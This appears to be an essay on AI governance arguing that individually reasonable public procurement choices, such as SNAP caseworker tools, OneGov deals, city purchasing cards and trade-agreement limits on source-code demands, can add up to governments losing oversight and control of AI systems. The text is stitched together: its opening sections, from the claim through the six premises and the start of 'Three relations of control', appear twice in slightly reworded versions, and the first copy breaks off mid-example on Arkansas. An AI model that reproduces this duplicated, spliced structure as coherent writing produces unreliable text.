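# How individually reasonable procurement choices can add up to lost control over AI systems

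## The claim, and how public bodies buy AI systems

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. They buy AI systems much as they buy vehicles and office software, one contract at a time, and each contract has to make sense to the agency that signs it. One argument in AI governance is that a long series of such contracts, each defensible on its own, can leave governments unable to see, judge or stop what their AI systems do.

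A hypothetical state agency that decides who receives food aid has a growing backlog of applications and is losing caseworkers. It buys an AI system that reads each application, checks it against the rules and recommends a decision. The system costs less than new staff and works with the agency's existing records. A neighbouring state buys the same product, partly because it has seen it work there. Two years later, the first agency lets the system decide simple cases by itself and stops replacing caseworkers who retire. After ten years, hardly anyone in either state can process a caseload by hand, and the records are stored in the supplier's format. Nobody at the agency can explain why the system rejects a family's application, and nobody dares to switch it off, although no official chose this result and no single contract produced it.

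The agency is invented, but states are buying similar products. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Blake, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for errors in cases under SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs. The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. The reporter Rebecca Plevin, a guest on Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), warns that automating this work carries its own risks.

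How much the software does by itself varies widely. One assistant, from Anthropic and a nonprofit partner, answers caseworkers' questions about policy, but the caseworkers still decide who is eligible, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). The company Promise sells an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of several steps on its own, to process applications for help with energy bills. The agent processes a case in under two minutes, while a trained reviewer takes five to ten. Reviewers now check the agent's results.

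### The stages of a purchase

A public purchase starts with a need and moves through a specification, a tender, an award, a contract and, some years later, a renewal. Different people make the decisions at each stage. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out how US federal agencies should buy AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined how agencies actually buy it in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth.

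The need usually starts in the office that runs the programme, when managers decide they need software to reduce a backlog or an error rate. OMB tells agencies to bring in a mixed team at this point, with people from contracting, IT, privacy, civil rights, law and budgeting. The team also has to judge early whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the system's output would be the main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. An AI caseworker that settled claims would count. Sometimes a supplier includes AI in a product before the buyer has identified a need for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot, though GSA had set no requirement for one.

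Programme staff, technical specialists and contracting staff then write the specification, which states what the system must do and how the agency will measure it. OMB prefers specifications that fix the outcome and leave the method to the supplier. Officials at all five agencies where GAO held interviews said technical specialists were hard to find. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team buying AI for benefits claims struggled to decide what to score bidders on.

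In the tender, the agency publishes its requirements and suppliers submit bids. A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the agency's money, runs this stage. OMB wants agencies to ask for portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices in the tender documents, so that they can afford to change supplier later. Evaluators then score the bids, and the contracting officer awards the contract. OMB requires agencies to test the systems on offer, as far as practicable, before choosing one. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that city governments follow a similar process, based on interviews with nineteen employees of seven US cities. Only some of the cities put every contract before a public council meeting for approval.

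Lawyers and contracting staff negotiate the contract with the supplier, and its terms determine what the agency may do once the system is running. OMB requires the contract to state who owns the data and the code, and to let the agency test the system regularly, for example every quarter, on data the supplier cannot see. OMB also asks agencies to consider making the supplier announce new AI features before adding them. A separate official must authorise the system before it goes live, and the agency is then responsible for monitoring it.

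When the term ends, the agency decides whether to extend the contract, hold a new tender or stop. OMB's rules cover new contracts and extensions of older ones, and OMB asks agencies to work out, where practicable, the conditions under which they would retire a system. Lessons from a system's first users do not always reach their successors. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model they used to assess disaster damage from aerial images did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record of it, and FEMA hired the supplier for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

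Governments acquire a lot of AI without a formal tender. City employees can buy a cheap tool with a purchasing card, accept a donation from a company, work with a university or use a free chatbot, and suppliers add AI features under contracts that a city signed years before. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most guidance on responsible AI buying does not apply to the majority of AI acquisitions, because its writers had formal tenders in mind.

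Federal agencies have quicker routes too. They can order from catalogues whose prices GSA has already negotiated. Since April 2025 GSA has also run a programme called OneGov, which negotiates deals for the whole government, including ones with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under OneGov, GSA settles the price and the main terms, and each agency decides whether to order. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the programme had saved over $1.6 billion and GSA had agreed to extend some of the deals. Speed is a large part of the attraction. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. But a buyer that takes a quick route can lose some of the terms it would want. One FEMA team used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then found that it could not require the supplier to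 test the system after the award.

### What governments buy, and how much

Chat assistants are the most familiar purchase. Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*, reports that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel office, use large language models, and that the office has four AI tools available. Agents are also sold through OneGov. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, CORAS Ink OneGov Deal to Widen Federal AI Access*, describes a discount for federal buyers on an agent platform named Gary.

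Agencies also get a good deal of their AI through software they already have. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US International Trade Commission found no AI uses to report beyond features of ordinary commercial products, mainly Microsoft's Copilot and Teams. Such features can fall entirely outside the federal buying rules because OMB exempts common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor part.

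These products differ in how far anyone can inspect or predict them. A product described as an "AI caseworker" could belong to any of the five classes in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026). Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers write out. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn from data, but experts can read only the glass-box ones. The other two classes are general-purpose systems and agentic systems.

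Federal spending on AI has grown very quickly. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) tracks the money through contract records, and *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts the contracts and agencies. "Committed" money is what agencies have obligated to suppliers. "Potential value" is what the contracts could total if agencies used them in full.

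| US federal AI contracts | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Number of contracts | 472 | 961 | 1,743 |
| Committed | – | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | – | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value. The Department of Commerce has AI contracts worth $197 million and the National Archives $110,000, while more than 400 of the 441 federal agencies have none. A few large suppliers, including Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, dominate the total value, while 87 percent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts. AI is still a small part of what the government buys. Total federal contract spending should pass $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to a Bloomberg Government projection quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026),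 so the $7.2 billion would be less than 1 percent of that spending even if all of it fell in that one year.

Spending is a poor measure of how widely agencies use AI, because a discounted chatbot or a feature inside a word processor barely appears in contract records. The yearly federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped to develop 72 percent of the systems in full operation for which agencies gave details. The inventory covers almost entirely civilian agencies because the Department of Defense does not have to report to it. The spending figures are almost entirely about defence, and no public count covers both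 well.

### The argument in six premises

The food-aid example runs several steps together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Each purchase is reasonable for its buyer. It has a local justification, a reason that makes it acceptable by the standards that bind that buyer, such as cost, compatibility or access to a market.
2. The effects of a purchase fall partly on other buyers and on later choices. One state's contract changes what its neighbour will find cheap or safe to buy, and what the state itself can buy next time.
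3. The buyers come to depend on suppliers they cannot quickly replace. They would suffer serious harm if a supplier withdrew or changed its service. One route to this is lock-in, in which the cost of switching, or other buyers' choices, keeps a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.
4. The buyers' oversight capacity shrinks. This is their practical ability to see what a system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene.
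5. With systems that act on their own, weaker oversight becomes lost control. The step has a counterpart in the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, on which people lose influence over society little by little as AI replaces them in its institutions.
6. The loss is hard to undo.

The conclusion needs all six, and if one fails, the problem is a different one. If the purchases were unreasonable, the problem is bad buying, and training buyers better would fix much of it. If oversight declines but this doesn't lead to lost control, the result is a familiar and expensive government IT problem. And if agencies could reverse the loss within a year or two, it would be a setback of a kind that governments often recover from.

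### Three relations of control

The word "control" covers three different relations in this argument, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A buyer controls its supplier when it can get the supplier to deliver what it wants and can leave if the supplier will not. OMB asks for contract terms that support this control: the right to test, portable data, and an option to make the supplier return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

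The public controls the buyer when voters, legislators, courts and auditors can find out what an agency has bought and make it change course. That control failed in New Orleans. As Johnson and colleagues recount, the public learned only in 2018 that the city's police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal never triggered the usual checks, such as a council debate, and council members did not know about it.

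People have control over an AI system when they can decide what it does and stop or correct it when they want to. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled and elderly residents could get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

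## The claim, and how public bodies buy AI systems

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. They buy AI systems much as they buy vehicles and office software, one contract at a time, and each contract has to make sense to the agency that signs it. One argument in AI governance is that a long series of these contracts, each defensible on its own, can leave governments unable to see, judge or stop what their AI systems do.

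In a hypothetical example, a state agency that decides who receives food aid has a growing backlog of applications and is losing caseworkers. It buys an AI caseworker, a system that reads each application, checks it against the rules and recommends a decision. The system costs less than new staff and works with the agency's existing records. A neighbouring state buys the same product, partly because it has seen it work in the first state. Two years later the agency lets the system decide simple cases by itself and stops replacing caseworkers who retire. After ten years hardly anyone in either state could process a caseload by hand, and the records are stored in the supplier's format. When the system rejects a family's application, nobody at the agency can explain why, and nobody dares to switch the system off. This result built up over a series of decisions rather than through any single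 contract, and no official chose it.

The agency is invented, but states are buying products of this general kind. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for errors in cases under SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs. The national error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent. The reporter Rebecca Plevin, a guest on Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), warns that automating this work can carry its own risks.

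How much the software does by itself varies widely. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes an assistant that answers caseworkers' questions about policy and leaves the eligibility decision to them. The company Promise goes further with applications for help with energy bills. It has built an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of several steps on its own. The agent processes a case in under two minutes, compared with five to ten for a trained reviewer, and the reviewers now check its results.

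### The stages of a purchase

A public purchase starts with a need and moves through a specification, a tender, an award and a contract, then a renewal some years later. Different people decide at each stage. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, set out how US federal agencies should buy AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, studied how agencies buy AI in practice. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four agencies in depth.

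The need usually comes from the office that runs the programme, when its managers decide they need software to reduce a backlog or an error rate. OMB tells agencies to bring in a team at this point, with people from contracting, IT, privacy, civil rights, law and budgeting. The agency also has to judge early whether the use is "high-impact", which means that the system's output would be the main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. An AI caseworker that settled claims would count. Sometimes an agency gets an AI tool without having identified a need for it. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had set no requirement for.

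Programme staff, technical specialists and contracting staff then write the specification, which states what the system must do and how the agency will measure it. OMB prefers specifications that set the outcome and leave the method to the supplier. Officials at all five agencies where GAO held interviews said technical specialists were hard to find. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team buying AI for benefits claims struggled to decide what to score bidders on.

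In the tender, the agency publishes its requirements and suppliers submit bids. A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the agency's money, runs this stage. OMB wants agencies to ask for portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices in their tender documents, so that they can afford to change supplier later. Evaluators then score the bids, and the contracting officer makes the award. OMB requires agencies to test the systems on offer before they choose, as far as practicable. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), which draws on interviews with nineteen employees of seven US cities, found that city governments follow a similar path. Only some cities put every contract before a public council meeting for approval.

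The contract determines what the agency may do once the system is running. Lawyers and contracting staff negotiate it with the supplier. OMB requires the contract to specify who holds which rights in the data and the code, and to let the agency test the system regularly, for example every quarter, on data the supplier cannot see. Agencies should also consider requiring the supplier to announce new AI features before adding them. A separate official must authorise the system before it goes live, and the agency is then responsible for monitoring it.

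When the term ends, the agency decides whether to extend the contract, hold a new tender or stop. OMB's rules cover both new contracts and extensions of older ones, and OMB asks agencies to work out, where practicable, what conditions would lead them to retire a system. Later users may not hear what the first users learned. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model used to assess disaster damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record of it, and FEMA kept the supplier on for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

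Governments also acquire plenty of AI without a formal tender. City employees can buy a cheap tool with a purchasing card, accept a donation from a company, work with a university or use a free chatbot, and suppliers add AI features to contracts that a city has already signed. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most guidance on responsible AI buying does not apply to the majority of AI acquisitions, because it was written for formal tenders.

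Federal agencies can also buy more quickly by ordering from catalogues whose prices GSA has already negotiated. Since April 2025, GSA has also run OneGov, a programme that negotiates deals for the whole government, including agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under these deals, GSA settles the price and the main terms, and each agency decides whether to order. Robles (2026) reports in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* that by August 2026 OneGov had saved over $1.6 billion and GSA had agreed to extend some of the deals. Speed is a large part of the attraction, since leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. But a buyer can lose some of its terms by taking a quick route. One FEMA team used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then found that it could not require the supplier to test the system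 after the award.

### What governments buy, and how much

Chat assistants are the most familiar purchase. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel office, use large language models, and that the office has four AI tools available. Agencies can also buy agents through OneGov agreements. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, CORAS Ink OneGov Deal to Widen Federal AI Access*, describes a discount for federal buyers on an agent platform named Gary.

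A good deal of AI also arrives in software that an agency already has. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports no AI uses beyond features of ordinary commercial products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Teams. Such features can fall outside the federal rules for buying AI, because OMB exempts common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor part.

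These products differ in how far anyone can inspect or predict them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, and the term "AI caseworker" could describe any of them. The classes are hand-coded systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote; glass-box systems, which learn from data but can still be read by experts; black-box systems, which experts cannot read; general-purpose systems; and agentic systems.

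Federal spending on AI has grown very quickly. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) tracks the money through contract records, and *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts the contracts and agencies. In the table, "committed" is money that agencies have obligated to suppliers, and "potential value" is what the contracts would total if agencies used them in full.

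| US federal AI contracts | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Number of contracts | 472 | 961 | 1,743 |
| Committed | – | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | – | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value. The Department of Commerce has AI contracts worth $197 million and the National Archives $110,000, while more than 400 of the 441 federal agencies have none. A few large firms, including Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, dominate the total value, and 87 percent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts. AI is still a small part of what the government buys. Bloomberg Government projects that total federal contract spending will pass $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026), so the $7.2 billion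 would be less than 1 percent of that total even if it were all spent in that year.

Contract spending is a poor guide to how widely agencies use AI, because a discounted chatbot or a feature inside a word processor barely appears in contract records. The yearly inventory of federal AI uses lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped to develop 72 percent of the fully operational systems for which agencies gave details. The inventory covers almost entirely civilian agencies, because the Department of Defense does not have to report to it. The spending figures are almost entirely about defence, so neither source gives a full count of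 the AI systems the government runs.

### The argument in six premises

The food-aid example runs several steps together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Each purchase is reasonable for its buyer. It has a local justification, a reason that makes it acceptable by the standards that bind that buyer, such as cost, compatibility or access to a market.
2. The effects of a purchase fall partly on other buyers and on later choices. One state's contract changes what its neighbour will find cheap or safe to buy, and what the state itself can buy next time.
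3. The buyers come to depend on suppliers they cannot quickly replace. They would suffer serious harm if a supplier withdrew or changed its service. One route to this is lock-in, in which the cost of switching, or other buyers' choices, keeps a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.
4. The buyers' oversight capacity shrinks. This is their practical ability to see what a system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene.
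5. With systems that act on their own, weaker oversight becomes lost control. The step has a counterpart in the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, on which people lose influence over society little by little as AI replaces them in its institutions.
6. The loss is hard to undo.

The conclusion requires all six, and the kind of problem that remains depends on which one fails. If the purchases were unreasonable, the problem is bad buying, and better-trained buyers would fix much of it. If oversight declines but this doesn't lead to lost control, the result is a familiar and expensive kind of government IT problem. If agencies could reverse the loss within a year or two, it would be a setback of a kind governments often recover from.

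### Three relations of control

The word "control" covers three different relations in this argument, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A buyer has control over its supplier when it can get the supplier to deliver what it wants and can leave if the supplier won't. The contract terms that OMB recommends support this control by giving the buyer the right to test the system, making data portable, and requiring the supplier to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

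The public controls the buyer when voters, legislators, courts and auditors can find out what an agency has bought and make it change course. That control failed in New Orleans. As Johnson and colleagues recount, the public learned only in 2018 that the city's police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. Council members did not know about the deal. Palantir had donated the software, so the deal never triggered the usual checks, such as a council debate.

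People control an AI system when they can determine what it does, and can stop or correct it when they want to. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide home-care benefits under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state over the algorithm and won, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for over a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Without that understanding, officials could not correct the algorithm, though they could have switched it off at any time.

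An agency can have a cooperative supplier and still run a system that neither can predict. It can also fully control its software without the city council knowing that the software exists. Responsibility is similarly divided. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a debate over whether the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it should answer for a bad decision.

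Premises 1 and 2 mainly concern the public's control over the buyer, since they are about the standards an agency has to meet and the effects those standards may leave out. Premise 3, on dependence, concerns the buyer's control over its supplier. Premise 4 concerns all three relations, because an agency that cannot see what a system does will have trouble managing the supplier, answering to the public and correcting the system. Premise 5 concerns only people's control over the AI system. Premise 6 is also about losing that control, but the ways to reverse the loss, such as ending a contract or passing a law, belong to the other two relations.

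## When a single purchase counts as reasonable

Premise 1 is that each purchase is reasonable for its buyer. A purchase is reasonable in this sense if a competent official could defend it given the buyer's duties, budget and information at the time. The duties are whatever law, policy and superiors require the buyer to weigh. The budget includes staff time as well as money. The information includes anything the buyer could have learned with effort proportionate to the purchase, so an agency cannot excuse a careless choice by saying it never asked.

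This standard is easier to meet than "best for the buyer", because several bids can meet it at once. US law applies a similar test. Companies that lose a federal tender can protest to GAO, which rejected one protest because the agency's choice was "reasonable, adequately documented, and consistent with the terms of the solicitation", meaning the tender documents. In another GAO case, an agency's evaluators had high confidence in two bids, one at $4.21 million and one at $4.88 million. The contracting officer chose the more expensive bid, partly because the bidder knew Google's Gemini AI well. An officer who preferred to save the $670,000 could probably have defended choosing the cheaper bid too.

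Whether a purchase is best for the government also depends on its effects on other agencies and on legislators. A buyer whose duties do not cover those effects can ignore them and still buy reasonably. Even the best purchase available to the buyer can be bad for the government as a whole.

Officials who weigh such effects run a legal risk. Marx (2026), in *GAO Sustains Protest of VA's Past Performance Evaluation*, describes a protest that succeeded because the Department of Veterans Affairs had not followed the evaluation criteria in its own request for quotations. Losing bidders also protest when they suspect an agency of using unstated criteria, as one did unsuccessfully in a GAO case about an Air Force contract. If an evaluator marks down a bid because nobody can inspect the system, but the tender documents do not mention inspection, the losing bidder can argue that the agency used an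 unstated criterion. Officials who want to consider oversight therefore have to say so in the documents before the bids arrive.

### Efficiency, and what the score leaves out

Saving money is the most common justification. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, names growing financial pressure as one of two main drivers of the public sector's turn to digital technology. City employees also see saving money as a duty. One told Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, that staff see themselves as "stewards of residents' tax money". Four of the nineteen people in that study had seen their city turn down an AI system because it cost too much.

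In a scored tender, evaluators carry out this duty by giving bids points. In one of the cities, ten evaluators each gave every bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to pick three bidders for a live demonstration. Cities also run IT reviews, which commonly check security, ease of use, ease of set-up and fit with existing technology. Most of the interviewees never mentioned privacy or surveillance when they described their criteria.

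Two suppliers might bid for the food-aid agency's tender. One offers a closed system that returns only recommendations. The other offers a system that also shows the reasons for each one, so that a caseworker can check and reverse it. The second system costs more to build, and each case takes longer because someone reads the reasons. For both price and time, the agency gives the better bid full marks and the other a proportionate share.

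| Criterion (marks available) | Closed system | Inspectable system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price (40) | $2.0 million: 40 | $2.5 million: 32 |
| Time per case (30) | 2 minutes: 30 | 3 minutes: 20 |
| Fit with existing records (20) | 16 | 16 |
| Project team (10) | 8 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 94 | 76 |

The closed system wins by 18 marks, and no evaluator has made a mistake. Oversight makes the inspectable system more expensive, which loses it 8 marks, and slower, which loses it 10, but the system gains no marks for allowing oversight.

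Adding a line for oversight does not necessarily change the winner. Suppose the closed system would earn 20 percent of the marks on that line and the inspectable one 90 percent, and the agency shrinks the other criteria to make room. If oversight counts for a tenth of the total, the closed system still wins, by 86.6 to 77.4. The two bids draw level when

94(1 − *w*) + 20*w* = 76(1 − *w*) + 90*w*,

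where *w* is the share of marks for oversight. This gives *w* = 18/88, or about 20 percent. An agency would have to give oversight more than a fifth of the marks to reverse the award, and defend that weight to whoever asks why it is paying an extra half a million dollars a year.

Agencies could instead make oversight a requirement for every bidder. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that principles such as human oversight rarely become concrete tender requirements, which leaves the design to suppliers. One of the clauses they suggest would require a case-handling system to let a human override every AI recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. A bidder that could not meet the clause would be disqualified, however cheap its product. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave testing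 it to later work. But it shows that the gap in the score results from how an agency chooses to write its tenders, which it could change without new technology.

### Compatibility with partners and existing software

Agencies often need interoperability, which means that systems can exchange data and work together. The food-aid agency might check wages with the tax office, receive documents from county offices and send payment orders to a bank. Suppose it has five such partners, all using the same data format, and connecting a product with a different format would cost $60,000 per partner. The agency would spend $300,000 before that product had processed a case. Even if the product were worth $200,000 more to the agency over the life of the contract than one that used the partners' format, it would be the wrong one to buy. The agency cannot order its partners to change their format, so it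 takes the format as given.

The software an agency already owns is similarly attractive. Staff know how to log in to it, the security team has approved it, and it already holds the agency's records. An assistant inside the existing office software can start work the same day, while a separate product needs its own approval and training. But this convenience comes with a loss of oversight. Six of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed had struggled to switch off AI features in software their cities could not do without. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker, but a video-call service is easier to replace than the software that holds a city's documents and email.

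### Market access and the rules on source code

Suppliers accept a government's terms because they want its business. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies that grew out of US state and local governments, publishes a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers on topics such as training data and testing. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), suppliers must now complete it to join the coalition or sell to its members. That takes little effort compared with the value of reaching so many customers. But suppliers also have reasons to reveal no more than they must, such as competition and the risk of lawsuits. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets, interviewed 19 suppliers and public employees, and found that suppliers often treated the form as marketing and left out details about design and testing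 that agencies needed.

Governments also strike bargains for market access, and a growing number of trade agreements restrict their demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. One is the USMCA, the 2020 trade pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada, whose text appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Under Article 19.16, no member may require access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. A regulator or court may still order a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court proceeding, with safeguards against leaks.

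The article's main purpose is to stop governments from forcing foreign firms to give up their technology. Canada could demand the code of an American hiring tool while investigating a discrimination complaint, but it could not make every American maker of hiring tools file its code before selling in Canada.

Lawyers disagree about routine audits, which fall between these cases. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran (Policy Options, 2026) argues that regulators get access only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, argues that laws requiring certification or advance checks would conflict with such rules. Sanchez-Graells, in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, finds this debatable because the exceptions allow disclosure for regulatory examination. The word "specific" in the USMCA text favours the strict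 reading, but "inspection" and "examination" could cover checks that do not begin with a complaint.

A government can still demand source code as a customer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, explains in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) that the USMCA's digital rules exempt government procurement. Sanchez-Graells, drawing on Irion's survey, reports that the other emerging treaties also leave public buyers free to ask for it. A Canadian agency could therefore include source-code access in its tender for an American system.

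The rule affects public buyers indirectly. If a law made every supplier submit its code to a regulator, all agencies would get products that somebody had already examined. Where a treaty blocks such a law, each agency has to bargain for access itself. Small buyers may have little chance to do so, because they often accept a supplier's standard terms. Sanchez-Graells notes that some treaties protect only negotiated contracts, which could be an obstacle for small buyers.

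The exemption for public buyers also varies between agreements. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, compares ten recent US trade agreements in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). All ten restrict demands for source code. CCIA describes most of them as exempting procurement, but only five of the clauses it quotes do so expressly: those for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia kept the widest exceptions, including access to software in critical infrastructure. If Bangladesh breaks its agreement and consultations fail, the United States may bring back its earlier tariffs on Bangladeshi goods. A trade ministry whose duty is to protect exports could easily defend accepting a limit on source-code demands to avoid those tariffs, while other departments would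 bear the loss of oversight.

The USMCA itself may change. The United States refused to extend it in its current form in July 2026 (AFP, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*, 2026). The pact remains in force until 2036 and now faces yearly reviews (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). ITIF wants to limit the procurement exemption to cases where a government shows that it must store data at home to protect sensitive information, and neither of the other two members objects.

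Policy Options reports that CCIA proposed an AI annex that would bar governments from demanding model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, as a condition of sale. This matters more for modern AI than a bar on demanding source code, because a learned system's behaviour depends largely on its weights. Its source code alone would not explain why it rejected a family's application. The request suggests that CCIA does not think the present article clearly covers weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and weights among the possible changes, none of which the three governments have agreed to.

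### How cities buy AI without a review

Tenders and treaties matter less when cities acquire AI without holding a tender. Johnson and colleagues found that most AI arrives outside formal tenders, though this is a judgement from interviews rather than a count of contracts. They interviewed nineteen city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. The sample leans towards large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

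Employees may use a purchasing card only below a set price. A procurement director explained that these thresholds use price to sort purchases by risk. That is sensible for office chairs, since a cheap chair can do little damage, but price is a poor measure of an AI tool's risk. One city ran a trial of a generative AI tool for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to a supplier that was allowed to train its models on it.

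Donations such as Palantir's in New Orleans fall below the same thresholds. Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract another government has already signed with the supplier. This saves months, but the city adopting it often has to accept the original terms without adding its own. Suppliers sometimes add AI features to existing contracts, and two interviewees said suppliers would not let their cities opt out.

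Some cities have closed part of this gap. One sends every deal with a company, including gifts, through a central review. Three have a separate review of AI systems, run by IT staff, that can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. One of those three built the review into an online purchasing system its employees already used, so that new AI systems would be hard to miss. Such central systems were uncommon among the other cities.

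Most of these routes can lead to reasonable purchases. An employee who spends $20 on a writing assistant, follows the rules and enters no sensitive data has done nothing wrong. The employee with the transcription tool is harder to defend, because a duty to protect residents' information applies whatever the tool costs.

### Ordinary bad buying

The main objection to premise 1 is that many purchases are unreasonable even by local standards. On this view, governments buy opaque AI because salespeople oversell it, lobbyists shape the rules and buyers do not know what to ask. Ordinary bad purchasing would then explain the loss of control, and the argument that reasonable choices add up to it would be unnecessary.

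Staff in smaller cities told Johnson and colleagues that they felt overwhelmed by hype about generative AI, and sales demonstrations shaped what cities believed the products could do. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the supplier the risk that it would give false answers. That purchase was not reasonable, because the risk was widely known and easy to ask about. Another city asked suppliers for a statistical measure of accuracy, but its staff could not tell whether the suppliers' answers were good.

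*A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), an older study with funding from Google Cloud, found similar gaps. Based on interviews with 11 state and federal officials in early 2022, it concluded that purchasing processes rarely took performance into account.

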